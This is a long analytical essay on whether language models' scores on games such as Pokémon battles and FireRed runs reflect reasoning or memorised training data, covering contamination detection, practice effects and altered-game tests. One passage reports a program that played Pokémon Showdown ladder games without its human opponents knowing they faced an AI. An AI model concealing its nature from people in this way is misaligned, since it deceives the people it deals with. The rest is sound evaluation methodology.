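Outsiders who can't search the training data can examine the model's behaviour instead. One approach uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a text. For a text of *n* tokens, the average loss is

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it).

A model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on. But common phrases and simple sentences also have a low loss, so a tester needs a baseline, such as the model's loss on similar text it can't have seen or another model's loss on the same text. The tester also needs the probabilities the model assigns to the text, which a company may not provide.

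Another approach is to give the model the first part of a test item and ask for the rest. An exact continuation of a long, unusual passage is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data. Failure is weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. This raised its average score by 8.8 percentage points over a version trained only on other material. The researchers scored each method by how often it would rate a random question from the training half as more likely to have been in the training data than a random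 unseen one. Guessing would score 50%. Average loss scored 75%, and the best method, which compares the model with a reference model, scored 89%. Asking the model to complete the questions scored only 53%.

The researchers then briefly trained the contaminated model with reinforcement learning on other problems. The rating for average loss fell to 61% and the best method's to 80%. With more reinforcement learning, average loss and similar methods did little better than guessing. Yet the model kept most of its unfair advantage, still scoring 5 points higher than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning.

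Simple forgetting can't explain this, since the scores stayed high. Further training on worked answers to other problems left the contamination detectable. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can shift the model's probabilities. According to their analysis, clipping makes the model's confidence in its correct answers grow more on unseen questions than on familiar ones, which shrinks the difference that detectors look for. When they removed clipping, the rating for average loss fell by 2 points instead of 14. In their mathematical argument, they assume that the reinforcement learning includes the benchmark questions. It didn't in the main experiment, so the experiment without clipping is the better evidence.

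Detection was even harder when the contamination came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took models that already reasoned at length and trained them on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, but the best detection method scored only 52% to 66% across the four models. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen, so there was little difference to detect. Most leading language models now go through extensive reinforcement learning, so a clean result from these tests is weak evidence that they are uncontaminated.

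### Why games are harder to check

The text of a Pokémon battle is created as the battle is played, and its exact sequence of turns will almost certainly be new. Searching the training data for a copy would therefore find nothing, even if the model had trained on millions of other battles. A looser search would find too many matches, since a line such as "Blastoise used Surf" must occur in a vast number of logs.

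Average loss has a similar weakness. The harness describes each battle in its own format, so the prompt may be unfamiliar even to a model that has trained on many raw logs. A tester could instead measure the loss on archived logs and compare those from before and after the model's training cutoff. But players' habits change, so newer logs might have a higher loss only because they contain newer strategies.

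Asking a model to complete an archived battle is a slightly better test if it focuses on the random parts. A model might predict the next move because it plays well, but it can't work out the exact damage from each hit, which varies by chance. If each hit has ten equally likely results, the chance of guessing the next five correctly is 1 in 100,000, so a model that gets them all right has almost certainly memorised the log. Failure would again show little, because most logs probably appear only once or twice in any training set.

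The story part of the games is closer to an ordinary test, because a developer could search its training data for walkthroughs of the route, but finding them would not show how much they had helped the model.

Soft contamination is the more serious concern for battles. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as equivalent to a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. In a game, that could be any earlier battle with the same decision. A forum post advising Blastoise's player to expect the swap to Venusaur and use Ice Beam would also count. Training on some MuSR problems helped models solve others, so contamination can help a model even in a new battle.

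Plenty of public material could contaminate benchmarks based on Pokémon battles. Karten and colleagues released more than 3 million battles alongside PokéChamp, over 500,000 of them between highly rated players. The PokéAgent organisers have also streamed battles between language models, with the models' reasoning shown beside the action. A transcript of such a stream would pair each situation with an explanation and a move, much like a worked answer to a test question.

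Records of human play may also include games played by AI. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program that played just under two thousand games on Pokémon Showdown's public ladder between July and September 2026. Its opponents didn't know they were facing a program. If a developer collects those games as examples of human play, its next model will learn partly from another AI system. It is unknown whether any developer has trained on such records.

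### Training on the test task

A model can also have an advantage without having seen any test items or equivalents. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how developers prepare models for a kind of task, for example by including many multiple-choice questions in pretraining, and how this affects evaluation. The researchers regard such preparation as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

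They compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems. To separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of computing power, they fitted the formula

accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

where *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

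The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems to prepare for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and *θ* fell to about half a point on both tests, which suggests that the newer models' lead had come mostly from earlier training on similar material.

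Familiarity with the test questions is an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear lead when the researchers scored models by the probability they gave to each answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points, so they must have been better at the multiple-choice format.

Practice also changed how scores grew with scale. Before practice, models stayed near chance on MMLU up to about 10<sup>22</sup> pretraining operations, roughly the amount used for Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, and then improved quickly, as if only large models had the ability. After practice on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, roughly the amount used for Pythia's 410-million-parameter model, and rose fairly steadily. Larger models still scored higher after equal practice.

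Unequal practice may also contribute to the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma3-1B, even if Google never deliberately trained either model to play Pokémon. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that developers can prepare models for a test indirectly, by choosing pretraining data according to how well it improves benchmark scores. So even if Karten and colleagues are right that competitive play is not an explicit goal of training, some models could be much better prepared for it than others.

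### Giving every model the same Pokémon practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same, sufficient practice before comparing them. This should be feasible in Pokémon battles for freely downloadable models. Researchers could convert the 4 million human battle records into the text format of the PokéAgent harness and train Gemma 3's 1-, 4- and 12-billion-parameter models on them. They would keep adding battles until extra practice stopped helping, then test each model against the same fixed opponents. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

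If the models scored about equally after the same practice, unequal practice or knowledge would be a good explanation for the original gap. If the larger models kept their lead, they might reason better, but they might also have retained more from the same battles, as larger models did in several of the memorisation experiments. Practice would also make battling more familiar, so the new scores would be weaker evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar tasks.

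Commercial models are harder to include because a company would have to train its model on the same data or let outsiders do so. The model may also have already had far more practice than the others. The remedy can still work if the other models get enough practice to catch up, but outsiders can't tell in advance how much they would need.

GameBoyWorlds comes close to this arrangement for Game Boy games. For each of five series, Ashok and colleagues provide one game for training and another only for testing. A system can practise on the training game without a time limit, but it gets no demonstrations, documentation or rewards. Every system therefore has the same opportunity to practise, but some models may already know the test game from pretraining. Ashok and colleagues reduce this risk by supporting ROM hacks, unofficial games made by altering existing ones, which they expect to be much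 rarer in training data.

### What laboratories are known to do

Some laboratories openly train models on games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built by further training Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model. Most of the data came from people playing games, and included their instructions, screen images, and keyboard and mouse actions. Google licensed commercial games for this, including *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. The team kept other games out of this training to test the agent on, including *ASKA*, a recent Viking survival game. SIMA 2 is a specialised agent, so this doesn't show that the ordinary Gemini models received the same data. Pokémon is also not among its listed training games.

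ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has gone further and trained a general computer-using agent partly on games. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on small browser games, some already public and others written by language models. A short program reads the score, level or remaining lives, so no person has to judge the play. The company also trains the agent on records of its own attempts at tasks. It uses the better attempts as examples to imitate in the next round of training and the worse ones in an earlier stage that resembles pretraining.

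A similar method would work for Pokémon Showdown, which is open-source and determines the winner of each battle. That makes training on Pokémon practical, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it.

Developers might also train on games to improve other skills. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), academic researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on simple visual games, and found that it improved on other kinds of reasoning problems. Part of the gain came from advice in the prompts on how to reason, such as measuring the distance to each apple in a game. If such training works well, a laboratory with no interest in game scores would still have a reason to use it.

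The evidence about OpenAI is more circumstantial. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that the start-up rejected a $500 million bid from OpenAI for its gaming videos. The bid's size suggests serious interest in game data, but it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted the videos for or whether it obtained similar data elsewhere. No public document establishes that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained their general-purpose models on Pokémon battles, and the suspicion that they did rests mainly on motive and opportunity.

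### Who should provide the evidence?

How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. Someone who reports only that a model plays Pokémon well doesn't need to know where the skill came from, but anyone who concludes that the model reasons because the game was unfamiliar has to show that it was unfamiliar. A lack of public evidence that the model was trained on the game is not enough to show this. Anyone who accuses a company of training on Pokémon also needs evidence beyond the fact that it could have.

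Developers are best placed to settle this because they have the training data. They could report how many battle logs the data contain and whether they used Pokémon or similar games in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also want them to release more intermediate versions of their models. If a model's battling improved sharply during one stage of training, researchers could look for the cause there.

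Fully open training data would allow much better tests. Showdown's logs have a distinctive format, so researchers could easily count them. They could then check whether a model plays better in match-ups that its data cover well, or train a second version without any Pokémon material and compare the two. Olmo 3 makes the counting possible now, although a 7-billion-parameter model may play too badly for researchers to learn much about the leading models from its results. Developers who publish their data also risk being penalized for it, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against assuming that other models are less contaminated than Olmo 3.

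Publishing only the training text would not rule out contamination, because a model may also learn by playing. It may generate its own battles during training, and the developer may not keep them. Outsiders would also need a list of the games and simulators used in training and how long the model played each one.

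## What do models remember about games, and does it help them?

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still ask the model about a game and compare its answers with its play. *PokemonChat* (2023) describes an early audit that used only questions. ChatGPT correctly listed the 18 Pokémon types. It repeated the list when the questioner insisted that it had left out a nonexistent type (Plastic, Sound, Space or Time), so it had evidently memorized the list well.

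### Quizzing models about adventure games

*FlashAdventure* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 34 browser games, mostly detective stories and escape rooms. To look for contamination, the researchers wrote ten questions about particular situations in five of the games and checked the models' answers against walkthroughs. One question asked what colour the tent is in *Camping Room Escape*, whether the player can enter it and what is inside. (It is yellow-green, and a player who enters will find a sheet of paper.)

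GPT-4o gave partly correct answers to three of the ten questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got all ten wrong. Yet Claude played better with the same harness, reaching an average of 6.6% of the milestones in the 34 games, compared with 4.6% for GPT-4o. With Anthropic's computer-use software, Claude reached 17.1%.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had knowledge from training that it failed to turn into action. The evidence for this is thin. Some answers were easy to guess: one of the three questions that GPT-4o got partly right asked what happens in a dating game when the player goes to work, and most people would guess that the character earns money. Ten questions are also too few to establish a difference. If three partly correct answers fell at random among the models' 20 answers, the chance that all three would belong to the same model is

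2 × (10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18) ≈ 0.21.

The difference in play is just as uncertain. With the same harness, the largest gap between GPT-4o and Claude in any of the five quiz games was a single milestone, in *Camping Room Escape*. GPT-4o had some knowledge of the tent but didn't take the right action there when it played. Claude, which lacked that knowledge, also failed at the tent, so both models may have run into some other obstacle, such as clicking in the wrong place.

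### The knowing-doing gap

The knowing-doing gap is the difference between what a model can say about a game and what it does when playing. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six games, found clear examples in NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. Models often climbed the first-level stairs out of the dungeon, which ends the game at once. When the researchers asked about this move in a separate conversation, the models correctly described what would happen.

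The researchers then asked seven models five questions about rotten food, overeating, the first-level stairs, making a monster invisible and praying to an angry god. They graded whether each answer was right, whether the model recognised that a player should avoid the action, and whether it avoided the action in play. GPT-4o's answers were all at least partly right, but it still ate rotten food and left the dungeon. Gemini 1.5 Flash got the overeating question wrong but avoided overeating in play.

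Recalling a fact is easier when answering a quiz question than when playing. The question "What happens when you ascend the stairs on level 1?" mentions the stairs and implies that something happens. In the middle of a game, a model has to recognize that what it knows applies to the staircase beside it, and Paglieri and colleagues asked for the next action directly, without prompting the models to reason first. But poor recall can't explain every failure, because models also died of overeating when the prompt warned them against it.

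Those models are now two years old, but newer ones show a similar gap in a business simulation. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models run an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, affected the weekly reports, and the models had to explain each order in writing. The researchers scored the result as

skill = (*C*<sub>rule</sub> − *C*<sub>model</sub>) / (*C*<sub>rule</sub> − *C*<sub>reference</sub>),

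where *C* is total cost. The rule simply orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores every warning sign. The reference is a program that receives the same reports as the model, uses Bayes' rule to estimate what is going wrong, and simulates possible futures before ordering.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. Their skill scores still ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two of them did worse than the rule, which ignored the reports. Those two identified problems slightly faster than the others and ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, but they seem to have spent more on protection than it was worth. The reference program knew the exact probability of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words. That advantage could explain why the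 models scored below the reference program, but not why two of them did worse than the rule.

A model may also infer more about a game than its statements show. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in games with hidden information. They decoded estimates of the hidden facts from the models' internal activity. These estimates were substantially more accurate than the models' own statements, but brittle. Acting optimally on them would have improved the result in about 95% of games.

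These two studies concern the state of a game in progress, which a model has to work out as it plays, whereas the NetHack quiz concerns fixed rules, which a model can memorize during training. Playing Pokémon requires both kinds of knowledge.

### Do models that remember more play better?

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares how well 11 models remember games with how well they play them. One of its six games is *Ace Attorney*, where the player is a defence lawyer looking for contradictions in witnesses' testimony. Fans have put transcripts online, so the researchers asked each model to write out the evidence list and cross-examinations from the first two cases. They then used a language model to score how close each version was in meaning to the real text, up to 1 per case. The two real scripts score about 0.6 against each other, so a total of 1.2 across both cases suggests little more than familiarity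 with the style. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Similarity to the scripts, both cases | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.66 | 6 |
| o1 | 1.65 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.57 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.22 | 0 |

Across all 11 models, the similarity between the scripts they reproduced and the originals had a correlation of 0.77 with game score. Memory probably helped, but stronger models tend to both remember more and reason better, so some correlation would appear even if no model used its memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 reproduced the scripts about equally well, but o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored more than four times as high.

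The researchers then tried to stop the models from using what they remembered. They paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", told the models to forget the game, and made them justify every action. For the six models in this test, the correlation between similarity and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers say the correlation disappeared and take this as evidence that success now came from reasoning. But with only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the new correlation runs from about −0.39 to 0.95, so the correlation may not have fallen.

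A check on *Super Mario Bros.* was even less conclusive. Six models had to order ten shuffled frames from the start of the first level, and the best was 31% accurate, against 9% for guessing. Models that ordered the frames more accurately also tended to play better, but again six models were too few to rule out chance. The task is also a poor test of memory, because someone who had never seen the game could order some of the frames by following the scrolling scenery.

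### Recall in the FireRed logs

The logs of Hu's screenshot-only FireRed run contain a clear case of recall. Fable 5's prompt included an instruction not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon. At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur, the model wrote in its notes that the rival would choose Charmander and start a battle. It also wrote a plan to go to Viridian City afterwards, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. It did not receive the parcel until turn 219.

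Later, on Route 3, the model identified an opponent in its reasoning as the boy with a well-known line about shorts, and mentioned trying to recall his team, which was not on the screen. Hu quotes no passage in which the model names the team, so the evidence shows that it recognised the trainer, but not that it remembered his Pokémon. The model also used the English names of people and places throughout, although the game was in Chinese.

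One log is enough to show that recall happened. The model could have guessed that the rival would pick the creature with an advantage over Bulbasaur, but it probably couldn't have guessed the name of the parcel, which the published prompt doesn't mention. The parcel appears in notes that the model wrote itself. The remark about trying to recall a team is weaker evidence, because Anthropic returns only a summary of the model's reasoning. Hu has released the logs, code and screenshots, so other people can check.

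A single run can't show how much the recall helped. Knowing about the parcel may have saved very few turns, because the only road out of the first town leads to Viridian City anyway. The rest of the journey was still slow. After beating the trainers in Viridian Forest, a small maze described in many guides, the model needed about 700 more turns to reach the next city, though it spent some of them catching a Pikachu.

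Hu tried to measure the benefit of remembering a game by running the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal. In three attempts totalling 763 turns, Fable 5 never got past Route 29, the first road in the game, whereas in FireRed it had delivered the parcel by turn 278. Hu infers that the model's progress depends on how much detail it remembers about a game. That may be right, but Crystal also has a different map and cruder graphics, and there was only one session of each game. A quiz on both games would have separately measured how well the model knew them. Hu planned a further run on an altered map, where remembered directions would be wrong.

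### When game knowledge misleads

In its public run of Pokémon Red, Claude correctly remembered that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City. It sometimes concluded that it could stay on Route 4 the whole way and avoid Mt. Moon, the cave where it kept getting lost. But its memory was incomplete. Mt. Moon lies between the two halves of Route 4, so there is no way round it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up two versions of a game. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model spent many hours in Pokémon Blue looking for tea, an item that was added in the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen. Players of the remakes give the tea to thirsty guards to get past them, whereas the original games use a drink from a vending machine. Google attributes fixations of this kind partly to how the system set goals and partly to advice from a second copy of Gemini, so the harness may have reinforced the false memory by repeating it.

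Hu saw a cruder mistake from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which confused the opening of Pokémon Crystal with Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where the original games begin. A system that looks facts up can also mix up versions, as Karten and colleagues found when access to wikis sometimes made theirs play worse.

How much a wrong memory costs depends on how soon the model abandons it. Suppose that acting on a remembered fact saves *s* turns if the fact is right and wastes *w* turns if it is wrong. If the fact is right with probability *p*, relying on it pays off when

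*ps* > (1 − *p*)*w*.

If a correct memory saves 20 turns and a wrong one wastes 500, as a long search for a non-existent item might, the model's memories need to be right more than 96% of the time to save turns overall. If the model gives up after 20 wasted turns, they only need to be right more than half the time. Fable 5 seems to have done something like this in FireRed. It predicted that the rival would take Charmander and then waited for the screen to confirm it.

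### Does knowing the walkthrough explain success?

A model that knows a game's walkthrough may still have succeeded without recalling it, because models don't always use what they know. GPT-4o answered questions about NetHack correctly but still left the dungeon when playing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remembered the *Ace Attorney* scripts but scored few points. To show that a success came from recall, a tester would have to show that the model does worse without the knowledge.

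Removing knowledge from a model is hard, and Fable 5's notes suggest that telling it to forget doesn't work, but adding knowledge is easier. Ahn and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints from walkthroughs when it got stuck in two games. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery set in a tea shop, the hints named the people to talk to and the items to collect, and Claude finished the game in 758 turns. Without hints, it had reached one milestone in 1,000 turns. In *Computer Office Escape*, it didn't reach the first milestone even with hints.

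A model that had memorised the detective game's walkthrough and used it would therefore have a huge advantage, and a good score would be weak evidence that it could solve mysteries. In the escape room, a memorised walkthrough would hardly have helped Claude. Each result concerns one model in one game, but together they suggest that testers should measure how much a walkthrough helps separately for each game they use.

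### Does failure despite knowledge point to reasoning?

When a model knows a game but still plays it badly, the game isn't necessarily testing its reasoning, because something else may be causing the failures. Models know the rules of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, yet most of those in *lmgame-Bench* often scored zero when playing from screenshots. Across the benchmark's games, 40% of runs without a harness did no better than random play, compared with 13% of runs with a harness that described the screen in text and kept a record of recent moves. The harness didn't change what the models had learned in training, so many of the failures without it must have come from poor vision or memory.

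Paglieri and colleagues isolated the effect of vision more directly by adding a picture to a text description that the models already had. In Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by moving words around, this cut Llama 3.2 90B's progress from 44% to 22% and GPT-4o's from 34% to 19%, even though the puzzles required the same reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's progress barely changed, so adding pictures can also change the models' ranking for reasons unrelated to how well they solve puzzles.

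Memory failures can also look like poor reasoning. In another of the benchmark's games, models searching a house for a coin kept returning to rooms they had already explored. But the harness showed them only the last 16 observations, so even a good reasoner might have gone back to a room that was no longer in the record. In an early run by Hu, a small model wrote in its notes that it couldn't move in any direction, then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns. This case is harder to classify because the bad note was a failure of memory, but a model that reasoned well would have tested it.

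A failure is better evidence about reasoning when the tester has checked what the model perceived. Deb and Krishnan could check this because their models received the reports as text and gave a diagnosis of the problem each week. When the diagnosis was right but the order was still wasteful, the model had probably not misread the situation.

There is no such check for the escape-room failure. Claude's first hint was to look at the pattern of books on a shelf and click the matching pattern on a computer. Ahn and colleagues blame weak reasoning about patterns, but Claude may have misread the books. Describing the pattern to Claude in words would help to distinguish these explanations. If it then clicked the right buttons, it had probably misread the books.

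## What happens when a familiar game is changed?

A tester can change a familiar game so that a memorised walkthrough no longer helps. The altered version should require the same skills as the original but differ in something the model could have memorised, such as the map or the starting position. If the model was relying on memory, its score should fall.

A fall can have other causes too. Roughly,

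score on the original − score on the altered game = *L* + *H* + *M*,

where *L* is what recall was worth on the original, *H* is what the model loses because the altered game is harder for anyone, and *M* is what it loses by acting on memories that no longer hold. A much harder game can cause a large fall even in a model that remembered nothing, so a tester has to keep *H* small or measure it.

### FireRed and Team Rocket

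Hu's *The Brave Wanderer*, a follow-up to the screenshot-only FireRed run, contains the most detailed comparison of this kind in Pokémon. Hu gave Fable 5 another 2,000 turns, this time on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a January 2026 ROM hack of FireRed. The player is a new recruit to Team Rocket, the criminal gang that the hero fights in FireRed, and starts in a warehouse that is a late-game hideout in the original. Both the hack and Hu's copy of FireRed were in Chinese.

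| | FireRed | Team Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after 2,000 turns | First badge, partway along Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Equivalent human play | About 2.5–3 hours | About 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Remarks about repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

Taking the middle of each range, an hour's worth of human progress cost about $27 in FireRed and $136 in the hack.

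The model kept much of its competence after the change. It handled menus, battles, catching and saving, and it updated its notes about as often as before (66 times, compared with 68). After losing to a fellow recruit, it wrote a battle plan, trained its team and won the rematch. It also worked out that it could surf on light blue water but not on dark blue. The model could have remembered most of what it knew about menus and battles from other Pokémon games, so Hu's claim that it taught itself these from scratch is doubtful. The rematch is better evidence of learning, since the model is unlikely to have read a guide to that opponent.

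The model couldn't find its way around. At turn 456, it stood facing the island's Pokémon Center but walked on because it was looking for the warehouse. At turn 1,570, it had a side quest involving a chef in the Pokémon Center, but it wandered back to the Rocket base. Shortly before the run ended, its notes still had a question mark beside a staircase that might lead to the town.

Hu attributes the failure to difficulty turning pixels into a spatial map, and rules out memory as the bottleneck. But between when the model saw the building and when it needed it, the harness had replaced the history, including screenshots, with a summary about 55 times. If the model hadn't written the location down, it no longer had any record of it. In FireRed, it could partly rely on what it had learned about the region in training. The hack may therefore have exposed poor note-taking as much as poor spatial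 mapping.

### How far to trust the comparison

Hu calls the hack a "zero knowledge" test, which is too strong. The hack shares its battle system and some locations with FireRed, and Fable 5 recalled that the official warehouse has doors with passwords. The model probably lacked the new story and the route through it. Hu infers this from the hack's obscurity and did not quiz the model to check.

Ashok and colleagues ran such a check on the fan-made games in their benchmark, Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism. Frontier models answered questions about how to progress through the official Red and Crystal almost perfectly, but got less than 30% right for the fan-made games. The models' play followed the same pattern. In addition to the contrast between Red and Brown, Gemini 3.6 Flash quickly obtained its first creature in Crystal but never obtained one in Prism.

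With one run per game, luck could account for some of Hu's result. Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* gives an idea of how much. It describes the same FireRed test with a cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 delivered a parcel and recorded the delivery in its notes, but dropped that line when it rewrote them. It went back to repeat the errand and lost about 470 turns, nearly a quarter of the run. It ended halfway through Viridian Forest without a badge. Hu thinks K3 fell behind Fable 5 largely because it remembered the story but not the map, though K3 may also be a weaker player.

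The harness may not have been identical either. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu explains that the FireRed prompt told the model what to put in its notes, while a later version let the model decide. Hu also removed some advice about keeping button sequences short. The Team Rocket post describes the harness as unchanged but doesn't specify a version. If the hack run used the newer prompts, a better baseline is Hu's run of Pokémon Sapphire, another well-documented game, which did use them. That run cost $93.87 and produced 34% more output than the FireRed run. The hack cost 21% more than Sapphire and needed about 34% more output, compared with 54% and 80% more than FireRed.

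The gap in progress, however, widens. In Sapphire, Fable 5 won its first badge at about turn 1,110 and reached the second gym leader before time ran out. The change of prompts could therefore explain much of the extra spending on the hack, but not the slow progress.

The count of "blocked" also rose by a factor of 3.4 partly because the model wrote much more in the hack. Per output token, the rate rose by a factor of 1.9. Both figures measure how often the model used the word, not how often it was blocked.

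Hu's biggest worry is that the hack's opening is harder. The warehouse is a maze, whereas FireRed begins in a small town with one road out. Measuring progress in human playing time partly corrects for this, because the maze slows people down too. It doesn't correct for things that are easy for people but hard for models, such as noticing a doorway in coarse graphics. The times are also rough estimates, and using the ends of their ranges, progress in FireRed could have been anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5 times greater than in the hack.

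Hu is a hobbyist working alone, which is no reason to dismiss the result, especially since the logs are archived. The case for it is stronger because Ashok and colleagues found something similar with another model, another harness and two other hacks, so a quirk of one warehouse can't explain the results from all three hacks. None of these comparisons isolates the model's familiarity with the game, though, because each hack also has a different map and story, and nobody has measured how much harder the hacks are.

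### A rearranged map

As a remedy, Hu proposes having models play official FireRed with its geography secretly rearranged. The graphics, creatures and battle system would stay the same, but a town that is to the north in the original game might be to the south. As of early September 2026, Hu's blog listed no results from this experiment, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

Rearranging a game's map could change its difficulty. If the tester redraws Pokémon's Viridian Forest, the new forest may be a harder maze. It would be safer to leave each area as it is and change only which areas connect. Even then, one arrangement might put the first gym next to the player's house and another might put it across the region, so the model should play several arrangements with about the same total distance.

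As with a shuffled type chart, a model that remembers the original could do worse on a rearranged map than one with no knowledge of FireRed. The tester could separate this effect from the loss of useful recall by adding a third version with the same rearranged map but new place names and scenery. In a hypothetical example, a model needs 1,800 turns to win the first badge in the official game, 3,600 on the rearranged map, and 3,000 when the names and scenery are also new. The increase from 1,800 to 3,000 estimates how many turns recall saved in the official game, and the other 600 turns come from relying on old directions. The estimate assumes that the new scenery is as easy to read as the old.

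Other changes would make different parts of a model's memory of the game useless. Pokémon fans have long used programs called randomisers, which can shuffle the creatures that appear in the wild or in opponents' teams while leaving the map alone. A model playing a randomised FireRed could still use its memory of the route, but not its memory of which creatures each gym leader uses. If randomising the creatures barely slowed a model down and rearranging the map slowed it a lot, then its memory of the route was more useful to it than its memory of the creatures.

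Gemini completed Yellow Legacy, which is also a ROM hack. The game mainly rebalances the battles of the official Yellow and keeps most of its story and map, so an ordinary walkthrough is still a good guide to the route. Without a matching run on the official game, Gemini's success doesn't show how much it relied on recall.

### Swapped chess pieces and altered laws

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested whether language models could tell if short sequences of opening moves in chess were legal, then repeated the test with the knights and bishops swapped in the starting position. The pieces move as usual, but some familiar openings become illegal. For example, a knight can no longer go to f3 on the first move, which is one of the most common ways to start a normal game, but it can go to g3.

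GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, did well with the normal starting position but not much better than guessing with the swapped one. The rules of movement hadn't changed, so the second task probably didn't require much more reasoning. The researchers also checked whether models had understood the new arrangement by asking them where the pieces stood. GPT-4's failure illustrates the method well, but the model is more than three years old, so the result is a poor guide to how current models would do.

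Later work by Bateni and colleagues, cited in *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2026), also found that models performed well on known games and failed on variations of the rules. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, a model read short records of play and had to pick which of nine simple video games had produced them. Qwen3-8B was right about 80% of the time when it had experts' descriptions of the games, and about 45% when it had to write the descriptions itself from the games' names. It evidently remembered little about some of these games, so researchers shouldn't assume that a model knows the original game well. Changing a game that a model hardly remembers won't reveal much about recall.

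The largest recent fall in scores comes from *SciGame* (2026), in which nine models played games that required them to discover a scientific law from observations. The law was either real or altered to be counterfactual. With four observations provided, the models succeeded on 58.6% of the tasks the paper calls historical when the laws were real, but every model scored zero when the laws were counterfactual. On another set of tasks, the average fell from 21.3% to 8.9%. The paper suggests that familiar laws may stop models from accepting unfamiliar ones.

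A simpler explanation for at least part of the fall is that four observations may not be enough to identify an unfamiliar law, however well a model reasons, because infinitely many curves pass through any four points. A model that already knows the form of the real law can use the observations to check it or fill in the numbers. The result is therefore good evidence that models drew on recall when the laws were real, but much weaker evidence that they can't reason about the altered ones.

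The results were more informative when the models chose their own observations. On the second set of counterfactual tasks, GPT-6 Astra improved from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra dropped from 8.3% to 1.4%, which widened the gap between them from about 1 percentage point to 15. Neither model could simply have recalled the laws, so memory is a less likely explanation for this gap than for one on a familiar game, although Astra may have had more practice at designing experiments.

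### Is the changed game simply harder?

One way to rule out extra difficulty is to disguise a game without changing its structure. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is equivalent to a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
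| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Claiming 5 is the same as taking the centre in noughts and crosses, and every strategy for one game works in the other. But a model that has only memorised pictures of noughts and crosses would have nothing to match the numbers against.

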